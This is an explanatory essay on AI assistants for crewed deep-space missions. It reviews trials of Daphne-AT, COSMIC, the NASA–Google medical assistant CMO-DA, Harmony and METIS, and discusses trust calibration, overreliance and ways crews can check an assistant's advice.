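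These effects are large for a small experiment, but they come from young people who used the system for only about two hours, while a Mars crew would use one for years.

### Daphne-AT in HERA

The team then tested the assistant on several missions in HERA. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for the first, which ran from October to December 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The whole crew then worked together on six harder ones, again using the assistant for half of them. Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situational awareness.

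The later missions did not confirm this. Texas A&M Engineering reports that, after eight crews, Daphne-AT had made no significant difference to how long participants took to resolve anomalies.

The result on speed comes from 32 people in eight crews of four, but the trust scores from HERA cover only 16 of them. Some accounts of the HERA work give only the smaller number, which comes from a single campaign. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) describes a year of four missions, which would have had 16 crew members. The larger number almost certainly adds a second campaign of the same size. Selva mentioned two HERA studies in the podcast, and Marquez (2025), who ran a NASA study of crew scheduling in Campaign 6, was still waiting for matching data from Campaign 7.

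### Why the two results differ

Selva attributes part of the difference to training and experience. Someone who already recognises a failing carbon dioxide scrubber gains little from software that identifies it. The laboratory participants were graduate students, while the HERA crews were engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals who had also had more training on the habitat's equipment, more time with the assistant and more anomalies to practise on.

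In the podcast, Selva gave a second explanation, which may matter more. Without Daphne-AT, the students had to search a manual of about ten pages. The HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, adapted from real space station operations, which matched each pattern of readings with a likely cause and a procedure. Daphne-AT does much the same job for known faults. Selva now suspects that a chart is good enough, and perhaps faster, for simple or recurring anomalies, and that an assistant helps more when nobody knows what is wrong.

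The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the people, the training, the length of exposure and the paper alternative all changed at once. A further trial could give students the emergency chart. If Daphne-AT stopped helping them too, the chart would be the main reason. If it still helped, experience would look more important. Another trial could give trained crews faults that aren't on any chart, since help with those faults is closer to the reason for carrying an assistant.

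*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Daphne-AT's speech recognition became much worse in the habitat, probably because of echoes. Crew members needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were busy with equipment, but the software confused words such as "two", "to" and "too". The team dropped the language interface for that campaign. The baseline version also couldn't use anything the crew told it. If an astronaut checked a filter and found it clean, the assistant still couldn't rule out a clog.

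The HERA study found no significant effect, but it had only eight crews and could have missed a modest improvement. Its result is still the better guide for a trained crew dealing with familiar faults early in a mission. Other developers should likewise compare their assistants with the best one-page chart they can write, rather than with a manual that crews wouldn't choose to use in an emergency.

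### What a trust score can measure

Participants in both settings filled in a standard questionnaire on trust in automation, which Jian and colleagues developed in 2000. Josan (2024), in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, gives these averages:

| Setting | Participants | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
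| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working as crews | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

Professionals working alone appear to have trusted the assistant less than students did, but the difference of 4.7 points could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 4.1. Selva also found no significant difference in trust between the laboratory and HERA groups. The higher score for whole crews is just as uncertain. If that difference is real, it might come from discussing the advice with colleagues or from the extra weeks of practice, since the crew sessions came later.

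Individuals varied more noticeably. A couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant to use the assistant, and Selva thought at least one of them was also the mission's commander. They felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to keep control. The assistant proved accurate, so they may have relied on it too little. But they could not have known how accurate it would be, and a commander has good reason to check advice before acting on it.

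Trust questionnaires have a more basic weakness, which is that they record a feeling. Two crews could have the same score and behave very differently:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 30 | 30 |
| Correct advice followed | 18 times out of 20 | 18 times out of 20 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 times out of 5 | 1 time out of 5 |

These invented crews feel the same about the assistant, but only crew B is well calibrated. An experiment can tell them apart only if the assistant sometimes gives wrong advice. The Daphne-AT tests in HERA could not make this distinction because, as Selva said, the assistant "pretty much always provided the right answer". People do better the more they rely on such an assistant, so overtrust never shows. The HERA scores are therefore evidence about acceptance but very weak evidence about calibration.

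Observers can't always tell from behaviour whether an astronaut relied on the assistant. An astronaut who replaces a filter after the assistant recommends it may have been about to do so anyway. Experimenters can instead ask for the astronaut's own diagnosis first, then show the assistant's and record whether the astronaut changes their answer. Changing to a right answer is useful reliance, and changing to a wrong one is overreliance. The extra step takes time, so it is practical in training but not in most emergencies.

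Questionnaires are still worth keeping because they take only a few minutes, and a low score may be a sign that someone is about to stop using the assistant. But they can't replace a count of good and bad decisions.

### Whether explanations help

People might recognise a wrong diagnosis if they could see why the assistant had reached it. The Texas A&M team has tested this idea in a series of experiments. The first, *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022), had people work on simulated anomalies in two sessions. In one, the agent gave only a diagnosis and a recommendation, and in the other it also explained its diagnosis. The researchers measured performance, trust, workload and situational awareness.

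A later experiment also varied how often the agent was right. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, randomly assigned 30 people to an agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person again had one session with explanations and one without. Explanations improved performance, situational awareness, trust and people's confidence in their own answers. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on trust.

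This combination is worrying because it suggests that an assistant can gain trust by explaining itself without being right more often, and that people may trust an inaccurate assistant about as much as an accurate one. With only about ten people at each level of accuracy, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each participant also used only one agent and had no better or worse one to compare it with, as would be the case on a ship with one assistant. Selva told the podcast that in later studies trust rose and fell according to whether Daphne had just been right. Both findings could be true if people react to individual mistakes but their trust largely recovers by the end of a session.

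The newest experiment in the series, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), looks at uncertain diagnoses. Each participant completed two sessions in a randomised design. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Both sessions mixed cases where the evidence clearly favoured one diagnosis with cases where it did not. Participants performed significantly worse when uncertainty was high, but the fuller explanations were especially effective at improving performance in those cases.

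This is encouraging because it concerns decisions and not only feelings. If Daphne's first choice was equally accurate in both sessions, someone who always accepted it would have done equally well in both, so the improvement suggests that people used the extra detail to choose better among the possible causes. But the fuller version added both numbers, such as "60 per cent", and written reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

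Dutta and colleagues also measured reliance separately from trust, which partly answers the objection to questionnaires. Their results may not apply to explanations that a language model writes, because Daphne's justifications come from a limited set of known faults and readings, while a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 images with the help of an AI system. The system gave no explanation, a written one, a picture that highlighted the areas behind its decision, or both text and picture. Written explanations alone led to overreliance, while the combination was the most useful. When the AI was right but much of its explanation was wrong, the explanation made people's decisions worse. A spacecraft assistant could similarly show the readings it used beside its text, so that an astronaut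 can check whether the two agree.

Expertise gives some protection against misleading AI explanations. DHInsights reports a study of skin conditions in which AI explanations persuaded lay people more easily than clinicians, who resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. An astronaut may be an expert on one of the ship's systems and close to a lay person on another, so the same explanation might be safe for one crew member and misleading for another.

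Explanations can also be less accurate when a fault is harder to see. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* examines two common techniques for identifying which measurements led a program to its conclusion. On simulated thruster and reaction-wheel faults, both worked well when the fault was severe and less well when it was subtle. They also did worse when the program was poor at detecting faults. The weakness on subtle faults matters because a crew would need a detailed explanation more for a slow drift than for a pump that has plainly stopped.

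Timing also limits how useful explanations are. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes explanations, which look back at how a system reached its answer, from displays that show what it is doing now. The committee thought that people under time pressure will mostly decide from the displays, while explanations help them understand the system better for next time. During an emergency, an assistant could therefore show a diagnosis, its likelihood and the two or three readings behind it, and save the full reasoning for a review that evening.

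### What years of isolation change

On Earth, people learn which machines to doubt partly from other people's bad experiences. A Mars crew has one assistant and might see few of its serious mistakes. Correctly diagnosing all of the five or so urgent faults expected on a three-year mission would be weak evidence of reliability, because an assistant that was wrong 45 per cent of the time would still manage it once in 20 missions. Sixty correct diagnoses in a row would be much better evidence, since they would make an error rate above about 5 per cent unlikely. But the crew could collect that many only on routine faults, and success with those is little evidence that the assistant can diagnose an unfamiliar failure that spreads from one system to another.

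A crew's habits can also drift when nobody new arrives to notice. Space station crews change every few months, and a newcomer may ask why everyone skips a check. Four people on the way to Mars could gradually stop checking the assistant or stop listening to it, and each would see the other three doing the same.

The communication delay hardly affects reviews, so people on Earth can still help the crew judge how far to rely on the assistant. Ground teams can compare the crew's decisions with the faults later found, and point out if, for example, the crew has accepted the last 40 diagnoses without opening the data behind any of them. They can also test an identical copy of the assistant on new simulated faults and send the crew a list of the ones it gets wrong.

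Fading skills are a harder problem, because how far an astronaut should rely on the assistant depends on the astronaut's skill as well as the assistant's. Suppose that at launch an astronaut diagnoses a certain kind of fault correctly 85 per cent of the time, and the assistant 80 per cent. When the two disagree, the astronaut should normally go with their own judgement. If two years with little practice reduce the astronaut's accuracy to 65 per cent, it becomes sensible to follow the assistant, even though it has not improved. By then the astronaut is also worse at spotting the assistant's errors. Relying on it more means practising less, so the astronaut's skills fade further.

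The Daphne-AT results may apply differently as a mission goes on. A freshly trained crew may resemble the HERA participants, who did as well without the assistant. Late in the flight, the same people may be more like the students and gain more from it. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the assistant on a crew two years after training, but it is a reason not to discard an assistant just because experts don't need it in the first month.

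### A confidant that also gives technical advice

A crew that can't talk to family without a delay may come to value an assistant as company. Until recently, researchers had hardly tested this. Sharp, Kelson and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, searched for published studies that used virtual reality or AI to improve mood in isolated places. Their search ran to April 2024 and returned 3,390 records. The 19 studies that qualified all used virtual reality, and none used AI.

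Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026), in *COSMIC*, describe an AI companion for simulated missions at the LunAres station in Poland. It combines a language model with an animated face whose expression matches the tone of the conversation. It remembers earlier events and personal disclosures to build a "shared history" with each user, which its designers consider important for trust. It also offers guided meditation and takes the crew through procedures for simulated spacewalks. The designers want people to see it as both an emotional confidant and a practical tool.

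The study plan has up to 30 crew members spend at least 20 minutes a day with COSMIC during 14-day missions. In early pilot data, average loneliness fell from 40.4 to 36.6 on a scale from 20 to 80, and perceived stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0 on a scale from 0 to 40. The pilot was tiny (the averages are all consistent with five participants) and had no comparison group without COSMIC. People may also feel less stressed at the end of a mission because they are about to go home.

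The participants do not seem to have become very attached to COSMIC. They rated it −0.20 for stimulation on a scale from −3 to +3. Another questionnaire gave it 4.40 for friendliness but only 2.20 for trustworthiness, which suggests that people can like an assistant much more than they trust it. A separate set of trust questions produced a moderately positive 3.62, so even within one small pilot, measured trust depended on how the questions were asked.

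Two weeks is a short time, though, and attachment could grow over three years. Lee and See note that people respond to technology socially, and that trust influences how much they rely on it. Astronauts may find it harder to doubt an assistant that remembers their children's names, even though this does not make it better at diagnosing a pump. The COSMIC pilot did not test whether people who felt closer to the system were more likely to follow wrong technical advice. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same advice, some of it wrong. One group would get it from a companion they had talked to for weeks, and the other from an assistant that only handled equipment.

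Until someone has done that, keeping the two apart would be prudent. The companion could have its own name and voice and no part in diagnosing faults, while the technical assistant stayed plain and did not refer to private conversations. The drawbacks are that two systems need more computing power, and that an assistant that could draw on those conversations might sensibly suggest a second person for a difficult repair if an astronaut had slept badly. The crew may also grow fond of the technical assistant, since people become attached to robots and cars with no personality.

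Keeping the companion separate from the technical assistant would also let the crew restart the assistant without losing the memories they share with the companion. If one system did both jobs and held two years of shared memories, an astronaut might hesitate to shut it down or restore an older copy, even if it had started giving dangerous advice.

### Teaching a crew when to doubt

An assistant can help the crew judge individual answers by stating its confidence as a number. This is useful only if about 80 in every 100 diagnoses marked "80 per cent" turn out to be right. The assistant must also account for how rare the fault is, or a crew could see "99 per cent" beside an alarm that has a one-in-eleven chance of being real.

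A crew can't easily check the assistant's confidence figures during the flight. If it gives 25 diagnoses at 80 per cent confidence, about 20 should be right. But an assistant whose true rate was only 65 per cent would still get 20 or more right about one time in 12. Engineers would have to test the figures on thousands of simulated faults before launch, and those would include only faults they had thought of. When a fault is unlike the test cases, the assistant should say so instead of giving a precise percentage.

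A record of the assistant's past accuracy lets the crew check its stated confidence. The record should list results by type of fault and give the number of cases, because being right 3 times out of 3 is weaker evidence of reliability than being right 95 times out of 100. It should start again, or at least show a clear break, after every software update. Someone also has to find out what was wrong each time. If an astronaut replaces a filter and the reading returns to normal, the filter may have been at fault, or the astronaut may have reseated a loose cable while replacing the filter. Cases in which the crew rejected the advice are easy to leave out, but they are the only ones that can reveal disuse, meaning the rejection of good advice.

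The crew also needs practice with planted mistakes, because records cover only the mistakes that have already happened. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. A Mars crew could run two drills a month in which the assistant diagnoses a simulated fault, giving wrong advice in one drill out of five. Over 30 months, the crew would have 12 chances to catch a serious error, probably far more than they would get from real faults. Planting wrong advice in the ship's real operations would be too dangerous, and would teach the crew to suspect a test whenever the assistant sounded odd.

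The drills could make the crew trust the assistant too little if they came to think that a fifth of all its advice was wrong. Instructors should tell the crew how often the assistant errs in ordinary use, and review each drill right after it ends. They should count the correct advice that the crew rejected as well as the wrong advice that they accepted, because otherwise an astronaut could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

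Drills also work best when they teach the crew how to recognize a doubtful answer, such as a diagnosis that doesn't account for one of the readings, or one based on readings that a sensor fault would explain equally well. An astronaut who has learned only that the assistant is sometimes wrong will be more suspicious, but no better at choosing which answers to check.

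## Advice the crew cannot check

An astronaut who doubts an answer still needs a way to check it. On Earth, a specialist can check another doctor's diagnosis, but on the way to Mars the assistant may be the only source of the knowledge needed to do that. According to TechRound, astronauts learn resuscitation, first aid, how to use the medical kit, and the conditions that spaceflight can cause. Someone with that training could follow instructions for treating a kidney infection, but might not be able to tell whether the patient had one.

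Drills and reminders can help a crew that accepts diagnoses without opening the data, but not a crew that can't interpret the data it opens. That crew needs evidence from another source. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't provide any, because the assistant can defend a mistake with the same reasoning that produced it.

### Cheap tests and costly ones

A crew can test some advice in minutes, and other advice only by following it:

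| The assistant's advice | How the crew can test it | What a mistake has cost by the time it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The carbon dioxide sensor in the galley reads too high | Hold a portable meter beside it | Two minutes |
| The spare pump will restore the flow | Switch to it, watch the gauge, and switch back if nothing improves | A few minutes of weak cooling |
| The patient has a kidney stone | Scan the kidney with ultrasound | Half an hour, and the scan may miss the stone |
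| The patient needs this antibiotic | Give it and watch for two days | Two days, possible side effects and part of a limited supply |
| The patient needs an operation | None before the first cut | An injury that nobody can undo |

Even two days of watching is a poor test of an antibiotic, because the patient might have recovered without it.

Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *k* the share of mistakes that a check would catch, *L* the harm a mistake would do, and *c* the cost of checking. The check is worthwhile if

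*pkL* > *c*

Suppose a repair plan has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, a mistake would waste 40 hours of work, and an inspection would catch half of such mistakes. The inspection saves two hours on average, so it is worth doing if it takes 20 minutes but not if it takes three hours. For surgery, the loss from a mistake, *L*, is so large that almost any check would be worth doing, but it is hard to find one whose chance of catching the mistake, *k*, is much above zero.

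Designers can make more advice testable by breaking it into parts. "Give this antibiotic" is good advice only if the patient has an infection, the drug treats it, the patient is not allergic, the dose is right and the drug has not expired. Any crew member can check for allergies in the medical records, the dose on a printed card and the expiry date on the label. The diagnosis remains uncertain, but the crew has ruled out several mistakes that could kill the patient.

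### A medical assistant from NASA and Google

The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA) is meant to supply some of the medical knowledge a crew would lack. It supports the crew medical officer, the astronaut in charge of medical care, who may not be a doctor. Google built the prototype with NASA and says in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (2025) that it trained the system on spaceflight literature. According to AIwire's *Google and NASA Pilot an AI Medical Assistant for Deep Space*, an astronaut can describe a pain or show the assistant a picture of a swollen ankle, and it replies with structured steps. It timestamps and saves each recommendation so that doctors can review it later.

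CMO-DA consists of several specialised language models. One can guide an untrained person through an ultrasound scan of the kidneys or bladder, as Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* explains.

TechSpot's *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy* reports that three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed the assistant, CMO-DA, on three simulated cases in the 2025 trial. They judged how it questioned the patient, reasoned, diagnosed and proposed treatment, using a method from the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, which medical schools use to test students on staged cases. CMO-DA scored 88 per cent for an ankle injury, 80 per cent for ear pain and 74 per cent for flank pain (pain in the side between the ribs and the hip).

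Google's account gives no percentages, and the Jerusalem Post attributes them to NASA presentations. AIwire calls them diagnostic accuracy, while ITC.ua says they cover both diagnosis and treatment plan. Because there was only one case of each complaint, the percentages are probably the share of available marks the doctors awarded. If so, a score of 74 per cent would not mean that the assistant misdiagnoses one patient in four.

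Flank pain, the complaint a crew would find hardest to check, still received the lowest score. Anyone can see a swollen ankle, but flank pain can come from a pulled muscle, a kidney stone or an infection, and each needs different treatment. None of these accounts compares CMO-DA with an astronaut using a printed medical guide. That comparison matters because, in the Daphne-AT experiments, the assistant's advantage disappeared among trained crews who had a good one-page chart.

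NASA has since connected the assistant to a hand-held ultrasound device. Le (2026) reports in *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology* that the combination provided diagnoses in real time during a simulated mission. Le gives no accuracy figures. NASA is also arranging to use UpToDate, a reference database for doctors, to improve the assistant's answers.

The 2025 prototype ran on Google's cloud. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) describes a version that needs no connection, which NASA's Johnson Space Center developed with the software company Red Hat. It uses a program, RamaLama, that packages each model with everything it needs, so the model runs the same way on different computers. NASA is testing this version on the ground twin of a computer aboard the International Space Station, but it is not yet in use. The 2025 scores may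 not apply to it, because a model that fits on that computer could be weaker than the one in the cloud.

### The robot with an 85 per cent success rate

In October 2026, NASA and Google presented a robot that extends this work from advice to physical help. Dille (2026), in *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*, calls it a proof of concept. The robot would move equipment, organise tools and handle supplies. According to ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026), if an astronaut had severe back pain that might mean kidney stones, the robot could fetch and prepare the ultrasound equipment, and the crew medical officer would interpret the images and decide on treatment.

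The robot practises its movements in simulation before it handles real equipment. 24 Канал's *NASA привлекает Google к разработке нового робота* (2026) reports that the developers want crews to direct it by voice in tasks such as measuring vital signs or performing a simple scan.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions*, reports a success rate of 85 per cent and treats it as a sign that the robot is at an early stage. How often the robot would fail a crew depends on what counts as a success. If success means finishing a whole job, the robot would fail about one job in seven. If it means completing one movement, the robot would finish only about 44 per cent of jobs that need five movements in a row (0.85⁵), assuming that failures are independent and it cannot retry a movement.

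A crew could tolerate 85 per cent reliability more easily in a robot than in a source of medical advice. An astronaut can see that the robot has dropped the ultrasound probe and pick it up, but cannot tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one without the relevant training.

### Harmony and METIS

Seven volunteers tried a more general assistant, Harmony, during two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025, *Human-AI Interaction in Space*). Each volunteer was given 15 situations, five on each of three days, such as having to treat a dislocated shoulder, make pancakes from dried ingredients or purify water after a breakdown. They asked Harmony for help aloud, listened to its answers and then rated them.

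The average rating was 3.72 out of 5, and average confidence in the answers was 65.6 per cent. People accepted 71 per cent of answers at the first attempt, but the share varied by subject. All seven people accepted the first pancake recipe, while only three accepted the first answer about hypothermia and only two accepted the first answer about water.

Participants' average confidence was 69 per cent for the water answers and 64 per cent for the pancake answers, even though the water answers were rated much lower, at about 1.9 out of 5 compared with 4.7. Participants without relevant expertise repeatedly voiced doubts about the water and hypothermia answers but had no way to settle them.

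Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show whether the doubts were justified. A volunteer could dislike a correct answer because it was too short, or approve a dangerous one because it sounded complete.

The German Aerospace Center is leading work on METIS, the Mars Exploration Telemetry-Driven Information System, which is meant to make answers checkable. It combines a language model with a knowledge graph that links procedures to live sensor readings. Each answer links back to the stored information it came from so that an astronaut can verify it, as Oliver Bensch explains in Universe Today's *Astronauts on Long Missions Will Need Personal AI Assistants*. The system can also display procedures and warnings in the astronaut's field of view. Bensch's claim that the links ensure reliable answers is a design goal, and the article reports no trial that tested it.

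### Three open models and ten anomalies

Harmony's users judged answers by how good they seemed. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models' decisions with answers derived from physics. Three openly available models were tested on ten anomalies from seven mission designs, ranging from an undersea mine-clearing fleet to buoys on Saturn's moon Titan. Each model saw a numerical description of the anomaly and chose from a fixed list of actions. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in eight cases, Qwen3 in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five.

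Ten cases are too few to rank the models reliably. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would get eight or more right about one time in 18. A real fault also doesn't come with a list of options, and none of these missions had a crew.

The test also included no case in which the most cautious action was right, so a rule that always chose that action scored zero. The test therefore could not reward a model for holding back when it should, which is often what a crew would most want from it.

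More worryingly, the models' stated confidence averaged 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong, so a crew could have learned almost nothing from it. In one case, clocks were drifting on a swarm of tiny spacecraft near Jupiter, and Llama and Qwen both chose to correct them immediately, with a confidence of 0.92. They should have tolerated the drift, because the eight-minute correction would have taken more observing time than it was worth. In another case, on Titan, DeepSeek wrongly kept all the instruments running despite a 10 per cent shortage of power.

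All these models are well behind those available at the end of 2026. Harmony used GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, and the three open models belong to families released in 2024 and 2025. Current models, including those anyone can download, solve much harder quantitative problems, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a new assistant would be wrong. But a stronger model would also get the clock problem wrong if it did not know the downsides of the correction. And as obvious mistakes become rarer, a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be ones a crew can't spot.

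### What fits on the ship

The strongest models may not fit on board. *Exploration Medical Capability Clinical Decision Support System Architecture Recommendation* lists a crewed ship's limited mass, volume and power among the constraints on medical care in flight. Marco Pavone says in Stanford Robotics Center's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* that flight computers often have less capacity than those in robots on Earth.

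A language model is largely a long list of numbers that the computer must hold in memory. Llama-3.3-70B has about 70 billion of them, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Engineers can compress them to half a byte each, which reduces the total to 35 gigabytes but can make the model somewhat less accurate. Harmony ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Its developers first put a model on the computer itself, then switched to GPT-3.5-turbo over the internet because its answers were faster and more relevant. A Mars crew could not switch to an internet model. The team behind the NASA and Google robot has tried about 15 compact computers, looking for one that can run its software locally without using too much power, 24 Канал reports.

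The model on board will also become outdated. A crew that had left for Mars in late 2024 with GPT-3.5-turbo would still be on its mission. Ground teams could send a newer model, but the link may be slow. De Curtò and colleagues assume 64 kilobits per second for one link between Mars and Earth, at which a 35-gigabyte model would take 51 days to arrive and a one-megabyte procedure about two minutes. A crewed ship would probably have a much faster link, and at 10 megabits per second the model would arrive in about eight hours. The crew would then have to learn the new model's weaknesses. For most corrections, a revised document or a short warning about a known error is quicker and safer than a new model.

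Documents also go out of date, sometimes because of the crew's own work. In 2007, when astronauts used jumper cables to bypass a faulty power monitor on the space station, any diagram that still showed the monitor in the circuit became wrong. An assistant that retrieved such a diagram perfectly would still have misdescribed the circuit. The crew should record every repair, and the software should attach a warning to every procedure that involves the altered part. The record should include photographs, because a tired astronaut may write down what was planned instead of what they did.

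Medical guidelines for doctors on Earth assume gravity, a pharmacy and usually a hospital to send the patient to, so their advice may not suit a crew in space. NASA is considering training CMO-DA to recognise how weightlessness affects the body, according to ITC.ua. The assistant also needs an accurate count of the drugs left on board, or it may recommend one that the crew has used up.

### Citing the procedure

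The crew can often check an answer fastest by opening the document it came from. This catches invented steps, wrong doses and missing warnings, and it needs only careful reading. The software should display the passage directly from the document, because a language model could misquote it.

A citation can't show that the assistant chose the right document. An assistant that mistakes a kidney infection for a pulled muscle may still quote the muscle procedure perfectly. Similarly, a link to a live reading can't show that the sensor is working. The crew may also trust an answer more because it cites an official page, even when the page doesn't support it.

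### Asking a second model

A second model can catch a slip that the first made by chance or because of a gap in its training. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a fault has two possible causes and each model picks the wrong one 20 per cent of the time:

| How often the second model is wrong when the first is | Chance that they agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
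|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (independent mistakes) | 68 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 80 per cent |

In the last row, the second model only adds a false sense of security. Models from different companies can share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. In the clock problem, for example, Llama and Qwen both chose the wrong action, so the majority vote that De Curtò and colleagues recommend would have been wrong whatever DeepSeek, the third model, chose.

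Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In that experiment, with the randomness setting turned low, repeated answers agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, including in cases where the model was wrong.

A better check on a language model is something that works differently, such as a printed fault chart or a program that simulates the cooling loop. The check should use readings from separate sensors where possible. If it is another language model, it should answer before receiving the first model's conclusion.

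### Testing the patient or the machine

A physical test can expose a mistake whatever caused it. If the assistant says a valve is closed but an astronaut can feel fluid moving through the pipe, the astronaut can catch the mistake without knowing which document the assistant misread.

But tests can also be wrong. Suppose the symptoms make a kidney stone 70 per cent likely, and an ultrasound scan by an inexperienced user detects 60 per cent of stones but gives a false positive in 10 per cent of patients without one. If the scan shows a stone, the probability rises to 93 per cent. If it shows nothing, the probability falls only to 51 per cent. The crew can therefore act on a positive result but cannot rule out a stone after a negative one.

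The test is also less independent if the assistant runs it. CMO-DA could tentatively diagnose a stone, guide the astronaut's hand to the likely spot, and then interpret the image, so a mistake in the first diagnosis could affect both the scan and its interpretation. To reduce this risk, the crew could scan both kidneys in a fixed order and compare the images with printed examples before asking the assistant what they show.

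### A late opinion from Earth

Specialists on Earth can catch mistakes that every source on the ship shares, because they have newer research, larger models and experience of similar patients. If the offline CMO-DA flies, they could also run an identical copy of it and see how its answer changes when they correct a detail.

Ground support can help only if its advice arrives before the crew has to act. A patient with a kidney stone can often wait an hour for advice, but someone who can't breathe has only minutes. Sending a 20-megabyte ultrasound clip at 64 kilobits per second adds 42 minutes to the signal delay, so the crew should send a few still images first.

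Doctors on the ground see only what the crew sends. If the assistant summarizes the case for them, it may leave out a symptom that contradicts its diagnosis, and the doctors may confirm its mistake. The crew should send the original images, the measurements and the patient's own words. The doctors should write down their diagnosis before reading the assistant's.

### Refusing to answer

An assistant could decline to advise when it is likely to be wrong. This prevents harm from bad guesses only if the software can identify which answers are guesses. A rule requiring at least 90 per cent confidence would have let through the clock mistake, which two models made with 92 per cent confidence.

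Designers can base the assistant's refusals on facts outside the model. The software could withhold a drug recommendation if nobody has entered the patient's allergies, or a repair procedure if someone has logged a change to the part. These rules catch missing and outdated information, but not ordinary reasoning errors made when all the information is present.

A refusal can also do harm, because the crew may have nobody else to ask. If the assistant would choose the right treatment 74 per cent of the time and an untrained astronaut 40 per cent, refusing leaves the patient worse off on average. The assistant should say what information is missing and how to get it, such as "measure the temperature and test the urine". If the patient can safely wait for a reply from Earth, the assistant can hold back its recommendation until a doctor has answered. If not, it should give its best answer, label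 it as unchecked, and begin with the steps that would do the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong.
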